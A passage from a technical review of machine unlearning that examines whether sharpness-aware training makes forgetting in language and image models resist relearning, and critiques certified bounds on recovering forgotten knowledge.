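Even when the loss and direction are right, a model can be flat on the forget set and still carry the information. Suppose a model answers one question and has two weights, s and b, with s + b giving the log-odds of the correct answer. The original model has s = 5, which encodes the answer, and b = 0, so it is right 99.3% of the time. A developer suppresses the answer by setting b to −12. A model that never learned the answer has s = 0 and b = −1.1, so it is right 25% of the time. The table shows what the best perturbation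 of length 0.5 achieves in each model. The NPO loss uses β = 1 for simplicity.

| | Suppressed model | Model that never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (s, b) | (5, −12) | (0, −1.1) |
| Chance of the correct answer | 0.09% | 25% |
| The same, after perturbation | 0.18% | 40% |
| Rise in the NPO forget loss | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| Fall in the ordinary loss | 0.71 | 0.48 |

Under the NPO loss, the suppressed model is more than 100 times as flat as the ignorant one because its loss is almost at its minimum. But s is still 5, and resetting b brings the answer back. Under the ordinary loss, the ignorant model is flatter. An evaluator should therefore say which loss was used to measure flatness and report the same measurement for a retrained baseline.

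Fan and colleagues illustrate flatness by plotting the ordinary loss on the forget set as the weights move in two random directions. The loss surface around the NPO model is sharp, and adding SAM makes it smoother. But random directions in a large model are almost orthogonal to the direction that best recovers the forgotten information, so a smooth plot is weak evidence that a worst-case search would fail to recover it.

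Some researchers deliberately make the forget loss sharp. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, split an image classifier's weights into two parts. They train one part with SAM on the retain set, and the other to maximise sharpness on the forget set, so that the model overfits the examples it should forget. They base this partly on a proof about small two-layer networks. SAM normally keeps such a network from memorising noise, but when the network unlearns by gradient ascent, SAM does this only on the retain set and overfits the forget set about as much as ordinary training does.

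Tang and Khanna's evidence of successful forgetting includes resistance to membership inference, in which an outsider guesses whether an image was in the training data. Resisting membership inference is a different goal from withstanding relearning, so their results do not contradict those of Fan and colleagues. Tang and Khanna's results show that some kinds of unlearning do not require a flat forget loss.

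### Other ways to smooth the forget loss

Fan and colleagues also try four alternatives to SAM. The closest is the gradient penalty, which minimises ℓ_f + ρ‖g‖₂ directly. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, show how near the two methods are. If c is the strength of the penalty and ρ the length of the step used to estimate Hv, the update uses the gradient

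$$\Big(1 - \frac{c}{\rho}\Big)\,\nabla L(\theta) + \frac{c}{\rho}\,\nabla L(\theta + \rho v)$$

Setting c equal to ρ leaves only the second gradient, the one SAM uses. In tests, tuning c separately gave slightly better generalisation than SAM. On CIFAR-100, one network's error was 19.0% with ordinary training, 16.5% with SAM and 16.0% with the tuned penalty.

Dauphin and colleagues found that the penalty, when computed with exact second derivatives, improved networks with smooth activation functions but harmed those with rectifiers, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. SAM worked with both, because its step is long enough to cross the points where rectifiers switch on and off.

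A curvature penalty targets the change in the gradient instead of its length:

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \mu v) - \nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

The added penalty has strength γ and is about γμ‖Hv‖₂ for small μ. It is zero when the loss is linear, however steep the slope. For example, a forget loss with a constant slope of 10 would incur no penalty, yet a perturbation of length 0.5 could raise it by 5. Information can therefore still be easy to recover when curvature is low, unless the gradient is also small.

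Random smoothing replaces the worst perturbation with an average over random ones. If δ is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_f(\theta + \delta)] \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The slope term averages to zero because positive and negative noise cancel. The trace, tr(H), is the total curvature over all directions, so negative curvature in some directions can offset positive curvature in others. Random smoothing has the same weakness as random noise used as a recovery test, so it protects against typical changes to the weights but only indirectly against deliberately chosen ones.

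Weight averaging has no adversary and no radius. It keeps a running average of the weights saved during training:

$$\theta_{avg} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{avg} + \theta_t}{n + 1}$$

where n is the number of earlier versions already in the average and θ_t is the newest. The average often lies in a flatter region than the final weights do. In unlearning, however, it can also lie closer to the original model. If the weights moved away from the original in a straight line at a constant speed, averaging over the whole run would put them back at the halfway point.

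## What happens when unlearning is trained to withstand weight changes

Training unlearning to withstand small weight changes makes it harder to undo, but a slightly longer relearning run still recovers most of the forgotten material. The most detailed evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who ran their WMDP biosecurity experiment on Zephyr-7B with plain NPO and with NPO plus SAM at a radius of 0.01. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few random samples from the forget set and averaged the results over five draws.

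Their measure, unlearning effectiveness, is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so random guessing scores 0.75 and the original model, which is 63.7% accurate, scores about 0.36. The last two columns show how much of the lost accuracy came back, calculated using the original model's accuracy.

| Relearning | Effectiveness, NPO | Effectiveness, NPO with SAM | Lost accuracy restored, NPO | Lost accuracy restored, NPO with SAM |
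|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | – |
| 20 samples, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 | 45% | 11% |
| 40 samples, one pass | 0.39 | 0.50 | 93% | 64% |
| 60 samples, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 | 98% | 77% |
| 20 samples, two passes | 0.40 | 0.63 | 90% | 29% |
| 20 samples, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 | 98% | 40% |

After 20 samples, the model trained with SAM had regained only 4 points of accuracy, while the plain NPO model had regained 17. After 60 samples, the SAM model answered 55% of the questions correctly, up from 26% before relearning. That was still 8 points below the plain NPO model, which was back at about the original level. But the SAM model recovered more from 40 samples than the plain NPO model did from 20, so it needed fewer than 20 extra samples to regain that much accuracy.

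These gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of WMDP-Bio questions. With 1,273 questions, the sampling error of a single accuracy score is about 1.4 percentage points. However, the published results include only averages over the five draws, not the spread, so differences of one or two points mean little.

Showing a model 60 samples once involves as much training as showing it 20 samples three times. Both restored nearly everything without SAM, but with SAM, the 60 samples restored about twice as much as the 20. There may have been more ways around the protection with 60 samples, or the model may have learned more from them.

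### A test on models that describe images

Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, tried to stop image-describing models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. Their method, SARE, adds a SAM step with a radius of 0.05 to EFUF, an existing method that raises the loss on hallucinated phrases while preserving accurate ones. SARE changes only the layers that connect the image part of the model to the language part. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one non-existent object.

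| | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| After relearning on 60 samples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| After relearning on 140 samples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
| After light fine-tuning on about 10,000 samples of original training data | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

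On LLaVA, relearning on 140 samples undid 93% of EFUF's improvement and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, it undid 60% of EFUF's improvement and 26% of SARE's. This is a better result for SAM than the one on WMDP, but it is weaker evidence about removal. Hallucinating objects is a tendency rather than a stored fact, and the relearning samples teach it directly. A rise in the score could therefore come from new learning, and nobody has a version of either model that never acquired the tendency.

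### Which kind of smoothing helps

Fan and colleagues also combined NPO with the four alternatives to SAM described in the previous section. The table shows each version's general knowledge (MMLU accuracy) after unlearning and its unlearning effectiveness after relearning. Before relearning, every version's unlearning effectiveness was between 0.73 and 0.75.

| | MMLU | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three passes |
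|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| With random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With a curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| With a gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| With weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Weight averaging, which doesn't search for a worst-case perturbation, nearly matched SAM after relearning on 20 samples and left the model slightly more useful. Random smoothing matched SAM after relearning on 40. Resisting the lightest relearning therefore seems to require some smoothing but not a worst-case search. SAM's advantage is clearest after three relearning passes over the same samples, where only the curvature penalty comes close.

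The gradient penalty did worse than SAM, although the two are nearly equivalent at small radii. The range of penalty strengths tested may explain the difference. Fan and colleagues searched between 1 and 10, whereas a penalty equivalent to SAM would have a strength equal to SAM's radius, 0.01.

SAM also helped gradient difference, raising its effectiveness after 20 samples from 0.45 to 0.65. It helped representation misdirection (RMU) only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.42. RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while relearning can change all of them. Resistance improved when Fan and colleagues extended the perturbation from those three layers to layers 1 to 7. A defence trained against changes in a few layers apparently gives limited protection against changes elsewhere.

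### Choosing the radius

Fan and colleagues tried three radii on the Harry Potter task in MUSE. Before relearning, every unlearned model scored zero on both reciting the books (VerbMem) and answering questions about them (KnowMem), compared with 99.6 and 58.3 for the original model.

| Radius | Questions about the retain set | VerbMem after relearning | KnowMem after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
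| No SAM | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

A radius of 0.001 made little difference. At 0.1, judging by the scores Fan and colleagues report, the model forgot just as completely, but its knowledge of the retain set suffered. This conflicts with their statement that a radius of 0.1 prevents the model from forgetting effectively.

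SARE works well only within a similarly narrow range of radii. In a separate tuning experiment on LLaVA, Fang and colleagues found hallucinations in 44.0% of captions at a radius of 0.01, 29.1% at 0.05 and 29.5% at 0.10. At 0.15, hallucinations appeared in 50.2% of captions, no better than before unlearning. At 0.10, the model also became worse at answering whether a given object was in the picture. Developers would probably have to tune the radius again for each model and method.

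On the MUSE news articles, recitation after relearning reached 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it, compared with 58.3 in the original model. The relearning samples came from the forgotten articles, so the models could have learned some of the recited text from those samples instead of retaining it after unlearning. Fine-tuning the retrained baseline on the same samples would show how much, but the comparison does not include this test.

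### Unrelated data and adversarial prompts

Relearning on unrelated data tests an unlearned model without teaching it the answers. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the WMDP models on 60 samples of news text, school mathematics problems or sentences from film reviews. In each case, unlearning remained more effective in the model trained with SAM than in the plain NPO model. Since none of these datasets covers biosecurity, any knowledge of it that returned must have come from the unlearned weights.

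SAM also helped when the attack changed the prompt instead of the weights. An automated search for text to put before each question restored much of the plain NPO model's accuracy, but not that of the models trained with SAM or random smoothing. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the first few tokens of each answer, whose probabilities stay close to the original model's with plain NPO but move further away with smoothing.

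In the paper's sample responses, the model trained with SAM answered a biosecurity question with a string of repeated letters, whether or not the adversarial text was present. A model that had not been trained on the subject would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

### The cost to other abilities

NPO alone lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy by 14 points, and adding SAM lowered it by only 2 more. General damage therefore seems unlikely to explain SAM's resistance, because plain NPO did nearly as much damage and its forgetting was easy to reverse.

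The threshold in SAUL, which Choi and colleagues published in August 2026, is meant to limit this damage. They tuned several methods until Zephyr-7B scored close to chance on the biosecurity and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The model's MMLU accuracy was then 54.2% with SAUL and 41.4% with their implementation of Fan and colleagues' method. They caution that the methods differ in several ways, so the threshold alone may not explain the gap. They also ran Fan and colleagues' method with a radius of 0.000005, which is 1/2,000 of the value Fan and colleagues had used.

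Choi and colleagues used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, to separate the effects of SAUL's parts. They trained a model with one billion weights to forget 1% of the data, then averaged its scores on real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors.

| Version | Average score for retained knowledge |
|---|---|
| Full SAUL | 72.8 |
| Without SAM on the forget loss | 66.0 |
| Without the threshold | 57.3 |
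| Without either | 61.2 |

All four versions forgot almost completely. Applying SAM to the forget loss improved retained knowledge when the threshold was present and harmed it when the threshold was absent. One plausible reason is that a worst-case search makes each forgetting update more aggressive, so stopping those updates at a threshold helps protect the retained knowledge.

SAUL's scores are still far from a retrained model's. On the Harry Potter task, SAUL scored 0.8 on questions about the forgotten books and 48.3 on questions about the retain set, while the retrained baseline scored 28.9 and 74.5. Choi and colleagues' main experiments show that a sharpness-aware method can preserve more of a model's usefulness, but they do not include relearning, so they do not show whether SAUL's forgetting lasts.

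### Is flatness the reason?

Fan and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to a flatter forget loss. Fang and colleagues give the same explanation for SARE, but they found that measuring sharpness required too much computation for models of this size, so they used the increase in hallucinations after fine-tuning as a substitute. They therefore cannot tell from these results whether flatness causes the resistance, because they infer the flatness from the resistance.

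Image classifiers are a harder case for this explanation. Tang and Khanna made a ResNet-50 network unlearn about 5% of its training images, using the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. They built three forget sets according to how strongly networks memorise each image, meaning how much likelier a network is to classify it correctly if it was in the training data. Their score compares the unlearned network with a retrained baseline:

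$$\big(1-(R_0-R)\big)\,\big(1-(F-F_0)\big)\,\big(1-(T_0-T)\big)$$

R, F and T are the unlearned network's accuracies on the retain set, the forget set and test images, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. A network that matches the baseline scores 100%.

Adding SAM to a form of gradient difference raised the average score from 81.8% to 83.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.8% to 84.6% on ImageNet, but on moderately memorised CIFAR-100 images the score fell from 83.3% to 75.1%. SAM's higher scores came from better accuracy on the retain set and test images, while ordinary training often left lower accuracy on the forget set.

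Sharp MinMax, which makes the forget loss sharp in one part of the network, did even better. On the most strongly memorised ImageNet images it scored 86.5%, compared with 78.8% for ordinary gradient difference and 77.9% for gradient difference with SAM. However, the score favours heavy forgetting. If the baseline recognises 50% of the forgotten images and the unlearned network only 40%, the middle factor is 1.1, so falling below the baseline raises the network's score.

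In a smaller set of relearning tests, Tang and Khanna report that accuracy on the forgotten data rose less in networks unlearned with SAM. They also found that relearning had a limited effect on networks unlearned with Sharp MinMax, which they think is because the method keeps the two parts of the network separate. If both findings hold up, a flat forget loss is not the only way to resist relearning.

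In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) tried to separate flatness from other properties of a network. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data that can occur long after a network has fitted its training data. Using photographs of house numbers, they compared networks that had grokked with networks they had stopped training early and networks they had trained with SAM. They used SAM only in the original training, and applied the same unlearning methods to every network.

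After gradient ascent on the smaller of two forget sets, the early-stopped network recognised 11.8% of the forgotten images, the SAM network 8.7% and the grokked network 6.4%. The order was the same in all four combinations of method and forget set. Liang and Li conclude that flatness alone does not explain the advantage of grokked networks. They point to the gradients on the forget and retain sets, which were almost parallel in early-stopped networks (a cosine similarity of 0.999) but much less aligned in grokked ones (0.426). Updates that erase the forget set should therefore do less harm to performance on the retain set in grokked networks.

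The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Liang and Li did not measure sharpness in this comparison, so the grokked network might simply have been flatter than the SAM one. The low accuracies are also poor evidence of successful unlearning. A retrained network recognised 84% of the same forgotten images, and gradient ascent reduced accuracy on retained and new images to below 50% in all three networks, so much of what they measured was probably general damage. They also say that the grokked network beat the SAM network on every measure, but it scored lower on one measure of remaining abilities (16.4% against 17.8%).

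Tang and Khanna's results make the effect of a flat starting point even less clear. Using SAM for the original training on CIFAR-100 lowered the average score of the unlearning method gradient difference from 81.8% to 72.8%, while a version of SAM with a relative limit raised it to 84.8%. On ImageNet, neither changed the score much. None of these comparisons shows whether a flat original model makes later forgetting last.

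### Training against the test

A more serious objection is that SAM trains a model against the same kind of weight change that a worst-case recovery test uses, so the model could learn to pass the test without losing the information.

For example, suppose ordinary unlearning has moved the weights (a, b) of a network with output a·max(b, 0) from (2, 1) to (2, 0). A perturbation of length 0.5 can still raise the output from zero to about 1.03. Further training against perturbations of that length moves the weights to about (1.94, −0.5), where no perturbation of length 0.5 or less produces any output. In a test at this radius, the network looks more thoroughly unlearned than one with both weights erased, whose output can reach 0.125. But a has hardly changed, and at a radius of 1 the output can again reach about 1.03, compared with 0.5 for the erased network.

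The main reply is that relearning differs from the test used in training. It uses other samples and can move the weights much further than SAM's radius of 0.01. Changing every weight by only 0.00001 would move the model 84 times that distance. When the relearning data are film reviews or mathematics problems, the direction of the change also doesn't come from the forgotten material. SAM still slowed recovery under these conditions, so its benefit is not limited to the perturbations it was trained against.

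The independence is incomplete because Fan and colleagues judged which radius worked best partly by how much returned after relearning. More importantly, the reply supports a claim about resistance, not removal. In the WMDP experiment, relearning on 60 samples restored 77% of the lost accuracy despite SAM, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, as it was after plain NPO. The objection is therefore right about that model, and the relearning test revealed remaining knowledge that a search limited to the training radius might have missed.

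The forgotten material may also return more slowly because SAM made the model harder to fine-tune on anything, including material it never knew. An evaluator could check this by teaching the NPO and SAM models the same new facts and comparing how quickly they learn. If the SAM model learned just as quickly as the NPO model, its resistance would be specific to the forgotten material, though that material could still be in the model.

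A worst-case test of a SAM-trained model should therefore search well beyond the training radius, use the ordinary loss on the forgotten material, and take many steps from several random starting points. A one-step search at radius 0.01 would largely reuse the procedure that trained Fan and colleagues' model, so if it recovered nothing, that would mainly confirm that the training had met its objective.

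## Guaranteed limits on recovery near an unlearned model

When a search for forgotten material finds nothing, either the material is gone or the search was poor. A proof could settle which by setting an upper limit on recovery that holds for every weight perturbation within the radius. Useful limits like this do not seem to exist yet for large networks. Researchers have instead proved a limit for networks with random noise added to their weights. This limit is much easier to compute but guarantees much less.

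### A high quantile of noisy networks

Wang and colleagues devised the limit for a problem close to unlearning. They alter images before publication so that a network trained on them performs badly on unaltered images, and they want to know the best accuracy such a network could reach. They start from one trained network, with weights θ, and proceed as follows.

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
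2. Measure the noisy network's accuracy, A, on ordinary images.
3. Repeat this many times, starting from θ each time.
4. Sort the accuracies and read off a high quantile, a value that nearly all of them stay at or below.

For an unlearned model, A would be accuracy on the forget set. A can be any score computed from the weights. Wang and colleagues also apply the method to a small language network that classifies film reviews.

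The q-quantile is the lowest accuracy t that at least a share q of the noisy networks do not exceed:

$$h_q(\theta) = \inf\{\,t : \Pr[A(\theta + \epsilon) \le t] \ge q\,\}, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The theorem concerns what happens when the noise has a different centre, θ + v:

$$h_q(\theta + v) \le h_{\bar q}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \|v\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \bar q = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

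Here v is the shift of the centre and η is its maximum length. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse function. The left side is a quantile around a centre that nobody has sampled, while the right side is a higher quantile around the original centre, which an evaluator can estimate. Wang and colleagues call this value the certified (q, η)-learnability.

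The theorem holds because two noise distributions with nearby centres overlap heavily, so a set of weights that is rare under one cannot be common under the other. Among all sets with the same probability around θ, the one whose probability rises most when the centre shifts is the set of all weights beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the dimension along the shift then matters, and the centre moves η/σ standard deviations towards the boundary. The argument requires no assumption about the network. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proved the same bound for noise added to images, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates a closely related one that holds for any architecture.

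Suppose q is 0.9 and both η and σ are 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, adding η/σ, which is 1, gives 2.28, and Φ(2.28) is about 0.989. If 98.9% of the noisy networks around θ score 12% or less, then so do at least 90% of the noisy networks around any centre within 0.25 of θ.

### How many samples a larger radius needs

If the radius doubles to 0.5, the adjusted quantile rises above 0.999, and estimating it takes far more samples. The best of n sampled accuracies falls short of the true quantile with probability of at most q̄ⁿ. For 99% confidence this must be no more than 0.01, so

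$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln \bar q}$$

The table gives the smallest usable number of samples for q = 0.9.

| η/σ | Adjusted quantile | Share of noisy networks above it | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 1 in 89 | about 410 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,900 | about 8,900 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 1 in 108,000 | about 500,000 |

Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per network, enough to certify a radius of about 1.3σ. Their results fit this. With σ = 0.5, for example, they obtained limits up to a radius of 0.65 and none at 0.70. Their printed formula for the confidence level is off by one and would always return a limit, so they presumably used the correct version to compute the results. A thousand samples took about one GPU hour on CIFAR-10, so 500,000 would take about three weeks on the same GPU. Certifying a larger radius takes less computation if σ is increased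 instead, and Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.8 to reach a radius of 1.0.

The limit applies only to the images or questions used for scoring. To extend it to new ones of the same kind, Wang and colleagues add a margin of √(ln(2n/β)/(2N)), where n is the number of samples, N is the number of test items and β is the accepted chance of error. For the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the margin would be about 7 percentage points.

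### What the limit allows

For every centre within the radius, at least 90% of the noisy networks around it are guaranteed to stay at or below the limit. The centre itself, without noise, may be far above the limit.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight x, and its accuracy is 100% when x is within 0.0001 of 0.25 and 10% otherwise. An evaluator starts at x = 0 and adds noise with σ = 0.25. Only about one noisy network in 5,000 falls in the accurate range, so the limit for a radius of 0.25 is 10%. But a perturbation of exactly 0.25 gives 100% accuracy, and a search with the right clue would find it.

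Wang and colleagues' own results contain a clearer case. For one CIFAR-10 network trained without weight noise, they published a limit of 9.0% at a radius of 1.0. They had subtracted 4.7 points from this network's limits to compare networks with different starting accuracies, so the unadjusted limit is 13.7%. The network's accuracy with no noise and no perturbation was 14.7%, already above that limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to noisy networks. The search described earlier, which reached nearly 60% within a radius of 2.0, started from this network.

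Whether the gap matters depends on who adds the noise. In image classification, the defender can use a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, so the guarantee covers the classifier that people use. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to a network's weights to help its owner recognise stolen copies. The owner trains the network to give prearranged wrong answers to certain images. To check a suspect copy, the owner adds noise to its weights many times and takes the median accuracy on those images. For one CIFAR-10 network, this median is guaranteed to stay at 51% or more if the thief changes the weights by no more than 1.0. Bansal and colleagues say that the certificate holds only when the owner applies this smoothing, but the thief cannot avoid it because the owner runs the check.

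Someone trying to recover forgotten knowledge has no reason to add noise. They would use the best weights they could find, which the theorem does not restrict.

In language models, random and deliberately chosen perturbations can have very different effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left its score on a test of refusing harmful requests unchanged. In the worst direction they could find, even a small step destroyed all the abilities they measured. These experiments measured damage rather than recovery, but they show that the behaviour of most noisy models is a poor guide to the worst case.

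### The noise is far longer than the radius

The noise vector has a typical length of

$$\|\epsilon\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}$$

where d is the number of weights. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so the length is about 830 at σ = 0.25 and 2,650 at σ = 0.8. The certified radius in the worked example was 0.25, about 3,300 times shorter than the noise. The length also hardly varies, so in practice every sampled network lies about 830 from θ. None of them tests the region within the radius.

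Noise of this size can ruin a network. The weight distortion method of Siddiqui and colleagues used noise of length 66 and then needed fine-tuning to repair the damage. If the noise reduces every copy to chance accuracy, the limit on CIFAR-10 will be about 10% even if unlearning removed nothing. A low limit may therefore mean only that the evaluator used too much noise. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the limit at a radius of 0.001 fell from 14.6% with σ = 0.1 to 10.5% with σ = 1.0. The adjusted quantile barely changed at such a small radius, so the extra noise must account for nearly all of the drop.

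Wang and colleagues address this problem by training the certified network to tolerate noise. They average the loss over 100 noisy copies of the weights at each training step, and gradually raise the noise's standard deviation from zero to 0.25 during training. The table compares such a network with the one trained without weight noise, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.3. It leaves out Wang and colleagues' adjustment for starting accuracy.

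| Training | Accuracy without noise | Certified limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weight noise | 14.7% | 15.0% | 0.3 points |
| With weight noise | 10.0% | 15.8% | 5.8 points |

Some noisy copies of the noise-trained network perform noticeably better than the network itself, so its limit reflects more than damage. Wang and colleagues treat the larger difference as a sign of a tighter certificate. Noise training is only a partial remedy, because it failed to converge in a reasonable time once the noise reached 0.3. When they certify at σ = 0.8, the noise is more than three times the level used in training.

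The limit can be roughly right for a noise-trained network. Wang and colleagues trained one such network on images they had altered to resist recovery. A search reached 13.0% accuracy using separate training images and 15.3% using the test images, while the limit for a radius of 1.0, without the adjustment, was 14.4%. But when they used ordinary training on the same kind of images, a search raised the network's accuracy from 11.6% to 72.4%, and most of the recovery in such networks came within a radius of 1.0. A limit computed on a noise-trained network is therefore a poor guide to recovery in an ordinary network trained on the same data.

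This is a serious difficulty for unlearning because the evaluator has to assess a particular model. Training it further with noise would produce a different model, and the limit would apply to that one. A more modest precaution is to score the same noisy copies on the retain set. If their accuracy is at chance there too, their low accuracy on the forget set is not evidence of forgetting.

### Carrying a limit over to other unlearned models

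Certified unlearning methods usually fine-tune on the retain set with random noise, so each run ends at different weights. Sampling a thousand noisy copies for every run would take a lot of computation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues therefore propose computing the limit once, at reference weights θ̂, and transferring it to other models.

Their first theorem restates the upper limit for unlearned models and adds a lower limit, which uses the adjusted quantile Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − η/σ). They state that both hold with probability at least q. This is right for the upper limit, but the lower limit is guaranteed only with probability at least 1 − q, which is 10% when q is 0.9. With q = 0.9 and η = σ, their formula puts the lower limit at the 61st percentile of the sampled accuracies. To hold with 90% probability, it would have to be at about the first percentile.

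The second theorem covers the transfer. It relies on (ε, ζ)-indistinguishability, the requirement that any outcome be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Let θ be a random draw from one of the two distributions and θ′ a draw from the other, while θ̂ stays fixed. The proof takes S to be the set of all weights within η of θ̂ and applies the definition:

$$\Pr[\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le \eta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\|\theta' - \hat\theta\|_2 \le \eta] + \zeta$$

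Rearranging gives the probability that the new model lies close enough to the reference:

$$\Pr[\|\theta' - \hat\theta\|_2 \le \eta] \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(\Pr[\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le \eta] - \zeta\big)$$

If it does, the first theorem applies to noise centred on θ′. The first line of the published proof has e^(−ε) where the definition requires e^(ε). This must be a misprint, because taking S as the whole space and ζ = 0 would give 1 ≤ e^(−ε), which is false for any positive ε. The next line has the correct sign, so the error doesn't affect the rest of the proof.

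A second discrepancy does affect the result. The theorem is stated for noise centred on θ′ + v, where v can be as long as η. The centre can then be 2η from θ̂, but the adjusted quantile allows for only η. The proof supports the claim for v = 0. Covering the extra shift requires 2η/σ in the formula instead of η/σ. For η = σ, this raises the quantile from 0.989 to 0.9995 and the number of samples from about 410 to 8,900.

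If draws of θ fall within η of the reference 95% of the time, with ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, the new model is near enough for the limit to transfer with probability at least 0.905 × 0.94, or 85%. A noisy copy of that model then stays below the limit with probability at least 0.9, so the combined probability is at least about 77%. The guaranteed minimum for the transfer probability falls to 35% at ε = 1 and to 0.6% at ε = 5.

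The assumption of 95% is very generous. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the same altered images, and the differences between corresponding weights had a standard deviation of about 0.01, which over 11 million weights gives a distance of about 33. The chance that an independently trained network lands within 1.0 of the reference is therefore practically zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that radius. Wang and colleagues argue that the certified set covers such networks because 0.01 is small next to the noise in each weight. But noisy copies lie about 830 from the centre, and one at a distance of 33 would be extraordinarily rare, so a limit that holds for typical copies need not hold for a network at that distance.

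Starting every run from the same weights would help, but the noise that certified unlearning relies on would still separate them. If each run ends with independent noise of standard deviation s in each of its d weights, two runs are typically s√(2d) apart. Keeping that distance below 1.0 in a ResNet-18 requires an s of about 0.0002 or less. Reducing the noise generally increases ε, which lowers the transfer probability. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe the limit as non-vacuous but report no computed limits alongside the theorems.

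### Limits that cover every nearby model

Some results do hold for every perturbation. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) quotes a lemma by Neyshabur and colleagues for networks that consist of n layers in sequence with rectifiers between them. If W_l is the weight matrix of layer l and U_l the change to it, and no change exceeds 1/n of its layer's norm, the output changes by at most

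$$e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{n}\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}$$

B is the greatest length of an input, e is about 2.718, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound can become too loose to be useful because it grows with the product of the layers' norms. With 18 layers, an input of length 1 and a change of 0.1% in every layer, the output can change by at most 0.05 if each layer has a norm of 1. If each has a norm of 2, the bound is about 12,800, which is too loose to rule out any recovery.

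Exact calculation avoids this looseness but works only for tiny networks. Bansal and colleagues cite a method that finds the smallest weight change needed to remove a watermark. Goldberger and colleagues, who developed it, had managed to apply it only to a network with 150 hidden neurons.

Certified unlearning limits recovery more directly than transferring a limit on noisy copies does. Let S be the set of weights from which some perturbation of length ρ or less raises accuracy on the forget set above t. The definition of indistinguishability applies to any set, so the probability that an unlearned model is in S is at most e^ε times the probability for a retrained model, plus ζ. The bound holds for the worst-case perturbation at any radius, with no noise added for the test. If 5% of retrained models would allow that much recovery, then with ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01 at most about 6.5% of unlearned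 models would. An evaluator cannot measure the 5% exactly, because a search may miss the best perturbation. But the bound also holds if S is instead the set of weights from which one particular search succeeds, so an evaluator can compare the two kinds of model fairly by running the same search on both.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions used to prove the certificate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that many proofs for deep networks assume a smooth loss or a particular form of curvature, which modern networks may not have, although newer methods avoid some of these assumptions. ε also has to be small for the bound to be useful. At ε = 5, the bound is above 1 unless fewer than 0.7% of retrained models allow the recovery.

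## What a recovery shows, and what a failure to recover shows

There are no useful guarantees for large networks, so an evaluator has to rely on what a search finds. Recovering the information suggests that it was still in the weights, and failing to recover it suggests that it was gone. Both inferences depend on assumptions that the search alone does not establish.

### From recovery to remaining information

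The argument from recovery runs as follows.

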